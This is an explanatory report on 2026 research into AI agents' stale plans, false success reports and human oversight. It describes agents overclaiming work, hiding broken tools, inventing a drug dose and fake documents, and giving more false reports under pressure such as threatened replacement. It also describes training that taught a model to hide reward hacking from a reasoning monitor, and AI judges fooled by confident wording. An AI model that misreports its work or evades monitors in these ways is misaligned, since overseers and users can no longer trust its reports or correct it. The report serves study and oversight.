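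When a change ruins an agent's plan, the agent has to notice the change and then make a new plan. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 tasks in which something changes partway through. In one, an agent arranges an insulin delivery, but an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours after the van has left. The agent has to find this out, cancel the first delivery and arrange a faster one. Thirty of the tasks become impossible, and the agent should say so.

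Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 20 models compared, completing 35.4 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 34.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 33.2 percent. Agents often failed because they continued with the original plan, for example by repeatedly trying a blocked route. They also misread the cause of an error, such as by mistaking a new regulation for a technical fault, or fixed part of the problem without checking that the whole task was now possible.

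Hui and colleagues then trained a small model on examples from which they had removed these mistakes, and on further practice tasks. Its score rose from 10.6 to 27.2 percent. That score is impressive for a model of its size, but eight of the larger models still scored higher, contrary to the abstract's claim that it outperforms frontier models. More than two-fifths of the gain came from the impossible tasks, where its score rose from 10 to 64 percent.

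Newer models don't necessarily try outdated commands less often. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where commands stop working partway through a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried outdated commands 2.38 times per task and its successor, Sonnet 5, tried them 2.33 times. Gemini 3.5 Flash tried them 0.93 times.

### Timing and drifting bricks

Physical devices add another difficulty because actions take time to have an effect. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested late 2026 models on tasks that include running a simulated smart home. An agent might have to leave a device on for a set time, check the result and cancel a later action if it has become unsafe. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of the 15 tasks that had them, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in 8, a difference too small to rank the models. The agents often scheduled an action correctly, but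 the device or the room was not in the required state at the deadline.

The same researchers had models build LEGO structures with simulated robot arms. In one case, a two-brick structure drifted about 21 millimeters, and GPT-6 dismissed this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another, the supporting bricks had moved about 70 millimeters, but Opus 5 declared the problem solved and kept planning to place the next brick at the old location. Both agents had new observations but misjudged them, so looking again would not have been enough.

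### Booking from an hour-old calendar

Suppose an agent reads a colleague's calendar at 10:00 and finds ten free slots, including Thursday at 3:00. At 11:00 the user asks it to book that slot. Whether the agent should check again first depends partly on how often the calendar changes. If other people book one of the ten slots at random every hour, there is about a 10 percent chance that Thursday at 3:00 is already taken. If nobody else can edit the calendar, the chance is close to zero.

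The agent must also weigh the time a check takes against the harm a mistake would do. If a check takes 2 seconds and a double booking takes 15 minutes to sort out, a 10 percent risk of double booking means an average loss of 90 seconds, so checking is worthwhile. The average loss equals the time spent checking when the risk is about 0.2 percent, which in this example happens 80 seconds after the agent reads the calendar. An agent that books within a minute of reading it could reasonably skip the check.

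To make this judgment, the agent needs the current time and the time when the calendar data were true. That time can be earlier than 10:00 if the tool returned a saved copy. The agent also has to account for any slots it has booked since then.

If the booking tool refuses double bookings, the agent can try to book and read the response. If it doesn't, someone could take the slot between the agent's check and its booking, so the safest design is a tool that books only if the slot is free at that moment. Even with that tool, an agent relying on the old reading won't offer a better slot that a cancellation has since opened.

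If a calendar booking times out, the agent can't assume the booking failed. The calendar may have recorded it before the connection broke, and trying again could create a second one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the action has already taken effect before repeating it.

Finally, the slot may be free while something else has changed, such as the meeting's location or who should attend. *BlindToChange* (2026) explains that an agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of. It can prioritize those most likely to have changed, but it may never recognize some of them as assumptions.

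### The strike on a school in Minab

Outdated data may also have contributed to a U.S. strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, but the cause is disputed. U.S. forces in the war with Iran used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing U.S. officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

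Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people would have been working in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a particular target. The press accounts also don't establish whether the people who approved the strike could see how old the information was. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026.

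## What AI agents report about their own progress and results

An agent that books a meeting from an outdated calendar will usually tell its user that the meeting is booked. If the user doesn't open the calendar, that message is their only evidence. Like a pilot's "traffic in sight," it reports a belief, and its wording is the same whether the agent checked the booking or only assumed it.

### Naming a wrong report

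*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as an agent's claim to have completed a task when that claim doesn't match the environment state, meaning what the databases, files or devices record. For example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database contains no refund. An agent that says it couldn't issue the refund has also failed, but the customer knows to try something else.

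*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "overclaiming" when an agent's final response reports work that the record of the run contradicts, such as reading a file the agent never opened. An agent that says it ran the tests, but didn't, has overclaimed even if the code works. If an agent reports a refund that never went through because a faulty tool confirmed it, the report is false, but the agent hasn't overclaimed because it didn't misreport its own actions.

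Showing that an agent deceived deliberately requires the most evidence. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of a goal. To rule out inability, researchers have to show that the agent had received the true facts, for instance in a tool message that a file didn't exist. The agent may still have overlooked that message, so they also need evidence that the false report served a goal.

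| Label | What the agent does | Evidence needed, besides the report |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | Fails and says so | The environment state |
| False success | Fails but claims success | The environment state |
| Overclaiming | Claims work it did not do | The record of its actions |
| Hallucination | States something that its input or the facts do not support | The input or a reliable reference |
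| Deliberate deception | Misrepresents what it knows, to achieve something | Proof that it had the facts, and signs of a purpose |

One false report can fit several of these labels. An agent that invents a test result has hallucinated and overclaimed, and may also have deceived.

### How often failures look like successes

Advani studied 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents used eight models from late 2025 and early 2026. Software compared the environment's final state in each run with the correct one and found that 8,146 runs had succeeded and 1,730 had failed.

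Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases in which the agent claimed success, such as "all set," and phrases in which it admitted failure or handed the customer to a person. This gave 616 false successes (36 percent of failures), 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human checkers agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels in a sample of 200. The method doesn't establish whether each claim was false, so an agent that truthfully says it changed a flight but forgets the customer's seat could still count as a false success.

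The share ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons in writing before it answers, but in these runs it tended to write reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False successes also varied between domains, making up 45 percent of failures at the airline and 47 percent at the shop, but only 3 percent at the phone company, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. An agent may be less likely to claim to have fixed a phone if the customer can see that it still doesn't work.

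That explanation is plausible but unproven. Only one domain let the customer check, it produced just 15 false successes, and phone repairs differ from refunds in other ways. Agents there may have passed more difficult cases to a person, which counts as honest failure. Advani treats the pattern as a hypothesis for future studies.

In AppWorld, a test in which agents operate apps such as email and shopping, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so researchers don't have to interpret phrases to tell which result an agent reported. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs by four older models and found that the agent had recorded "success" in 76 percent of them. This figure excludes two agent designs that recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result.

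### What a claim of success is worth

In the tau2-bench data, 8,146 of 9,876 runs succeeded, so an operator who had not yet read an agent's report would put the chance of success at 82 percent. Agents also claimed success in 616 runs that failed. Assuming that every successful run ended with a claim of success, a claim raises the chance to 8,146 out of 8,762, or 93 percent. If the ambiguous messages also count as claims, the chance rises only to 89 percent.

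The same calculation for each domain gives these results:

| Domain | Chance of success before reading the report | Chance of success after a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 89% |
| Shop | 78% | 88% |
| Phone company | 89% | 99.6% |

An agent that always claims success may be good at its job, but its claim doesn't change the 82 percent chance that it succeeded, because the operator would have received the same message if it had failed. The two AppWorld designs that always recorded "success" are examples.

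Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how useful their reports are. Suppose that both succeed on 82 percent of tasks and report every success. If an agent also claims success in 13 percent of its failures, 97 percent of its success claims are true. If it does so in 79 percent of its failures, only 85 percent are true.

### Why AI judges did worse than word counts

Companies often use another language model as a judge to read the record of each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with several sets of instructions and measured their AUROC, the chance that a judge would give a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

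The highest score any judge reached was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents hadn't seen, did not improve their scores.

The judges treated confident wording as evidence of success. They consistently rated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes, although both are failures and a good judge would find them equally suspicious. In AppWorld, which had no closing message to mislead them, they seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, and the best score was 0.54.

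Much simpler software did better. Advani trained classifiers on labeled runs to recognize words and word pairs that are more common in false successes. They scored about 0.83 on tasks left out of the training. In AppWorld, they used the sequence of commands instead of words and scored 0.95. In a typical false success there, the agent repeatedly read data, such as the contents of a shopping cart, but never issued a command to change it, as placing an order would require.

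The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labeled examples and the judges did not. The classifiers also depend on domain vocabulary. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, scored at most 0.70. The judges were older models, so current ones may do better.

Advani also reports that by flagging 10 percent of runs, the classifier catches 72 percent of false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. This comparison looks unfair because the reported figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge could catch only about a fifth of them by flagging 10 percent of runs. AUROC is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix of runs, and the classifier still scores higher on it.

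Even the classifier was wrong about half of the runs it flagged. It is useful for choosing which runs to examine, but looking up the refund in the database would settle the question. Advani recommends such direct checks when the stakes are high.

### Progress reports during a task

Many agent programs rely on the model to signal when a task is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which a customer's connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The speed measured 27.5, but the model signaled that the task was finished, and the program stopped.

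To test progress reports, they told agents in tau2-bench's phone company tasks to end every message with one of four tags, meaning that the agent was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. Software worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment. Before the agent's first action, the software accepted either of the first two tags, because the environment state is the same for both.

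Of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four usually left the tag out. The table shows how often some of the others gave the correct one:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

A formatting error would have made many of GPT-5.6 Sol's tags and all of GPT-6 Astra's invalid, but it is ignored in the last two rows. Like GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were fairly accurate mid-task but often reported a finished task as unfinished.

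When models reported the wrong stage, they usually reported an earlier one. This is unavoidable after completion, because there is no later stage. Mid-task, two of the three wrong tags are for earlier stages, so random errors would fall on an earlier stage about 67 percent of the time. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of mid-task errors did, which suggests that their reports tend to lag behind their progress.

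Wang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The mid-task errors were concentrated in tasks with several faults, where an agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix the next might call itself "ready to act," which is wrong under the rules but understandable. The errors after completion may have occurred because some models were waiting for the customer to confirm the repair, or didn't count handing the case to a person as completing it.

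In a second test, with scripted tasks, the main problem was missing reports. Models often did not report the stage, or used the next tool when they should have reported. Giving them the correct stage did not generally fix this, so identifying the stage was evidently not the only difficulty.

Circumstances could also change an agent's report without any change in its progress. When the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6 to 64 percent. The agents may have been reporting that their own part was over, but an operator who reads "completed" would probably think the whole task was done.

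### Reviews that skipped files

A longer report can mislead through what it leaves out. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, such as a company's billing software or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the agents to read in full. The researchers also asked the agents to explain how they had decided what the review would cover, and nothing encouraged the agents to lie.

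The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 percent. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had seen. The table covers only those incomplete reviews:

| Model | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
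|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

In three-quarters of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews, the user would not have learned that it had skipped files. Counting only explicit false claims would still make it look by far the most honest, so Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims misleading. Together, these make up 80 percent of the incomplete reviews.

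Agents that left gaps in their review missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

In a separate experiment, six models had to delegate part of the review to other agents. They covered more files, but 83 to 100 percent of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. Like a human operator, the main agent had to rely on self-reports from the agents it had delegated to.

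The researchers used only five review tasks and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates can't be applied to agents' work in general. However, the rates come from current or recent models in the software that customers use, which makes them more relevant than results from an artificial setup.

### Broken tools and missing files

Those agents could have finished the work, but in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. In some tasks, the tool for reading a file was broken. In others, the file did not contain the answer, or the agent had to download a document without a download tool.

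When the reading tool was broken, agents failed to mention it in 62.5 percent of runs on average, from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. In one run, an agent looked for a drug's dose, logged that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose. When the document they were supposed to download did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45 percent of runs.

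Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the report make the run look more successful than it was. The log of the missing dose is stronger evidence because it shows that the agent had the relevant fact, but it doesn't establish why the agent invented an answer.

Many tasks included an ordinary instruction to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice between several options, which made the problem worse by leaving no obvious place to say that the file wouldn't open. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the share of runs with an unreported failure fell by 23 to 40 percentage points. Telling the models not to guess and to report any problem reduced concealment by 33 to 48 points, but the rate remained between 25 and 50 percent. Operators can easily make both changes, which seem worthwhile even though they don't solve the problem.

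The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better. GPT-5 was the only one that never concealed the failure when the document did not exist. But in a very similar case, where the document existed and only the download tool was missing, it concealed the failure in 72.5 percent of runs.

### False reports in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 in which software developers used coding agents for ordinary work. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6 percent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work.

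The 22.6 percent figure is a share of complaints, not the share of sessions or reports that were false. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, and one session can contain several. The study also leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment. Counts of GPS interference based on pilot reports have the same weakness.

Tang and colleagues found that complaints of all kinds became less frequent over time, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. That share could grow without false reports becoming more common, because agents were making fewer other mistakes. Still, the growth suggests that agents' reports have improved more slowly than their code.

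### Testing for a motive

*DECEPEVAL* tests for deception using 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair give the agent the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. For example, an editor might warn that missing a deadline could lead to the agent's replacement.

All nine models gave more false reports under pressure than in the neutral version. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 had a much lower rate of false reports than Claude Opus 5 in the neutral version (3 versus 58 percent) but a higher rate under pressure (99.6 versus 83 percent). In tasks that involved reporting tool results, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2 to 37 percent under pressure.

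If an agent correctly reports a tool failure in one version of a test but conceals it in a version with added text, inability is an unlikely explanation, so the two results together are better evidence of deception than a single false report. But some of the added text conflicts with an honest answer, for example by asking the agent to preserve an earlier conclusion despite new evidence. An agent that complies may be following an instruction badly rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Either way, a test without deadlines or conflicting instructions can make an agent look more honest than it will be when an operator uses it at work, where both are common.

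### Looking for false reports inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers for the next layer. It might be possible to detect a false report from these numbers even when its wording gives no sign that it is false. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a risk score. The probe uses the numbers from the agent's first step, the last few steps before its report, and the report itself.

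The probe was tested on three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, using Guo and colleagues' tasks and similar tasks in which everything worked. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, while the best AI judges scored between 0.83 and 0.84. The risk was often already high before the agent wrote its report, which leaves time to intervene.

The researchers then made the agent stop and check whether the evidence supported its claims whenever the probe's score was high. When instructions pressed the agent to finish the task, these checks reduced false reports from 81 to 20 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 58 to 18 percent for Gemma3-12B. Instructions to be honest reduced them to 33 and 38 percent, respectively, without the probe, and to 10 and 14 percent with it. The main comparisons don't include an agent that checks its evidence at fixed intervals, so it's unclear how much of the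 benefit came from the probe's timing.

It's also uncertain what the probe detects. Every false report came from a task with something broken or missing, while many of the accurate reports came from tasks where everything worked. Part of the probe's score may therefore reflect that something had gone wrong, whether or not the agent admitted it. The researchers don't claim to detect lies, because a mismatch between the report and the run doesn't prove intent. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a closed model from its developer usually doesn't have.

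### How training can change the report and leave the conduct

Developers train agents partly by having a grader score their attempts and reinforcing whatever scores well. If the grader reads only the final report, an agent that convincingly claims to have finished the work can score as well as one that did finish, and better than one that admits it didn't. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of overclaiming. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for its o3 model making false claims about its own actions.

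False reports could also arise even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so easy that agents always do the work they report, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on long or tedious tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it.

OpenAI trained o3 to admit failure by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it when it said it had failed. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file reviews were released later, and 94 percent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The training may have helped with the kind of failure it covered, since it is much easier for an agent to notice that a tool is broken than that it never opened a file.

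Training can also make bad conduct harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is another self-report, and developers monitor it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning, so training acted on the reasoning as well as the solutions. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

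If the 26 percent rise applies to the hacks themselves, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for hacking would have shown a decline in hacking while it actually increased.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning it in the first run. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, a model penalized for what it writes can avoid the penalty by writing something else, which may be easier to learn than solving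 the task properly.

For this reason, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors, according to a passage from the report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same caution would make sense for probes. If a developer trained a model until a probe stopped raising alarms, the model might have become more honest, or its false reports might no longer produce the pattern the probe detects.

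## How people supervise AI agents, and which lessons carry over

A company that rents a closed model can't attach a probe to it, so its main protection against false reports is often a person who checks the agent's work. How well this works depends on what the person looks at and whether they know what to look for.

### Silent defects in a programming test

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. To finish a task, participants had to get the code through an automatic check. The researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the check missed.

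In one task, the code had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the version with the silent defect ignored refunds. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund should give zero, but this code would give $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. To find it, the participant had to think to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

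Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. The study gives no comparable rate for visible defects because participants had to fix those to go on. The other 43 silent defects stayed in the code for these reasons:

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
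| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness explains little. They recognized the defect 30 of the 35 times a test exposed it, so the hard part was thinking of the right test.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in the code. In a scheduling task, only one of 12 participants fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, yet their average confidence was 4.08. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, when anyone who had found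 a defect knew their checking had worked.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, so the improvement came from better checks, though practice may account for some of it. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

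A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits findings on complacency in other kinds of automation.

The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent. The tasks were also much smaller than most real software. The gap between confidence and performance is a more reliable result because it appeared for both easy and hard defects.

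### What developers check at work

Working developers do most of their checking before and after the agent's run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. These developers restricted what an agent could do, agreed on a plan with it, divided the work into small pieces and reviewed the code at the end. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, which is a sensible use of time when tasks are small and finish quickly.

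The developers reviewed code more closely when a mistake would have more serious consequences. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent run freely on a prototype for a demonstration.

When there was too much to read, the developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent more in areas they knew less about. One had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Interviews can't show how many errors got through as a result, but the programming test shows how relying on passing tests can fail.

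In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) checked whether Thomas Sheridan's model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots also fits the supervision of AI agents. The model has five stages: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. The researchers watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agents.

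The drawings kept much of Sheridan's model but added a stage for waiting, during which developers started other agents, did other work or watched videos. They also separated the review of finished work from live monitoring. Learning often meant updating instruction files for the agent to read next time. The model may fit less well than the drawings suggest, because the researchers had explained it before the developers drew anything. The added stages still matter, because a controller can't leave the traffic unwatched and review it afterwards, whereas a developer can often work this way safely if nobody uses the code before the review.

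### Better displays and more agents

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make reviewing an agent's work easier. In one of their studies, 12 people judged answers that an agent had found on the web, using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst.

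The researchers then built a display around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Developers increasingly run several agents at once, which adds the problem of noticing which one needs attention. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, tested a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a summary of each agent's work and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six programming jobs with the tool, and 20 minutes for six others without it:

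| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticed when an agent finished or needed help (rating, 1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (rating, 1–7) | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Felt in control (rating, 1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent (rating, 1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

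The last two differences were not statistically significant. Participants rated their own awareness, and such ratings tend to follow confidence more than knowledge, but the gain in completed jobs is solid. The researchers confirmed that each completed job made a real change to the code. However, they did not ask participants to review the code or measure how many errors they would have caught, so the tool may also have produced unnoticed mistakes faster.

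Some participants felt that they knew the work less well with the dashboard. Without it, they had to work out what an agent was doing each time they switched to that agent, which was tedious but refreshed their memory. An air traffic controller's display raises the same issue, since it may remove work that kept the controller's knowledge of the traffic up to date.

### The argument from aviation

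Researchers have studied bad data in aviation for much longer than they have studied AI agents, so it would be useful if the findings carried over. The case for this rests on four premises:

1. The supervisor depends on the agent's own account of its work.
2. An independent source exists, such as the environment state, logs or tests.
3. The supervisor has the time and skill to use it.
4. The agent's errors are not shaped by what the supervisor checks.

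Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison at a more basic level in *Humanwashing*. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" comes from systems such as robots, where a controller receives sensor readings and sends back instructions. An AI system that recommends a decision about a patient or a loan has no such loop, so the phrase makes human review sound more effective than anyone has shown it to be.

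This is a good objection to using the language of loops for systems that only give advice. But an agent that issues refunds or edits files reads the results of its actions through its tools and acts again, so there is a loop. A person is part of that loop only if they see those results in time to change what happens next. Someone who clicks "approve" on a summary may not meet that condition.

### Premise 1: dependence on the agent's account

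In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked an agent to order a pizza, then added garlic puffs and fries. The agent recorded in its log that three items were in the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. The developers who treated a plan as a record of the work relied on the agent's account in the same way.

A skeptic could reply that the dependence is voluntary. A controller cannot see an aircraft over the horizon, but the participant could have looked at the cart, and a developer can open the code. On this view, the lesson from aviation is irrelevant because the supervisor only needs to look.

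That is true of a shopping cart, but reading everything is rarely practical. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5. An hour of continuous output would take roughly six to nine hours to read, so most supervisors of busy agents will depend on some kind of summary.

A supervisor who reads everything does not depend on estimated, delayed or self-reported data, but can still miss defects. The participants in the programming test had the code in front of them and left 61 percent of the silent defects in it. Better data would not have helped them, but a list of the requirements that the automatic check had not covered might have.

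### Premise 2: an independent source

Supervisors of AI agents have better information than air traffic controllers when the agent's task is to change a record. The database entry for a refund is the record the supervisor needs to check, while radar only estimates where an aircraft is. Software can also record every command an agent issues and every response it receives. Engineers can often restore a copy of the database and replay the commands to find where an error occurred, whereas no one can repeat a flight to see where an altimeter went wrong. Replay doesn't work if the commands involved sending email or using a live website.

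A complete log helps only if the software recorded the agent's actions directly. The participant who was misled about the cart had read a log that described those actions in words, which can be as wrong as any other self-report. Tests can also mislead. If an agent misunderstands how refunds work and writes both the code and its tests, the tests will pass. A test written by someone who worked only from the requirements would avoid this common-cause failure.

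The bigger difficulty is that some tasks have no agreed state to look up, whereas an aircraft has one altitude. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to calculate the saving in different ways. One preferred the average price, for example, and another the highest, and looking up more data could not show which of them was right.

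Physical limits also help catch bad data in aviation. An airliner can't jump 50 miles between two turns of a radar antenna, so software can reject a position that implies it did. But no physical limit stops a database field from changing instantly from any value to any other.

Both problems have partial solutions. Even when a task is unclear, much of it consists of facts that someone can check. In six of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed. A display that marked the price as an estimate would have helped the others, whichever calculation they preferred. Rules can also partly take the place of physical laws. For example, a refund can't exceed the payment, and a balance must equal charges minus refunds. Someone has to write these rules, though, and they catch only errors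 that break them.

So the premise holds for refunds, bookings and file changes. It also holds for parts of a research report or software design, but the overall quality of such work is a matter of judgment.

### Premise 3: time and skill

In the programming test, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent. This is the best evidence that skill matters, and the difference is in the expected direction, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Time seems to matter too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although part of the difference would have been time spent on the repair itself.

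An air traffic controller trains for a particular area of airspace, while people often use AI agents because they don't know how to do the work themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this problem will get worse, because people who leave work to agents lose the skills they need to check it. The paper also describes approval fatigue, in which users who face constant requests for permission stop reading them. Some of its evidence is preliminary or self-reported, but research on automation has raised the same basic concern for decades.

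Experience with an agent may also go out of date. The UK controllers who worked safely with imperfect tools had learned when each tool tended to be wrong. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research showing that supervisors find it harder to recognize when a task is beyond a system's abilities if the system's behavior changes over time or it can produce a very wide range of outputs. AI agents can produce a very wide range of outputs, and their behavior changes because developers replace the underlying models every few months.

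Human review can make results worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A hurried reviewer may reject correct work as well as approve bad work.

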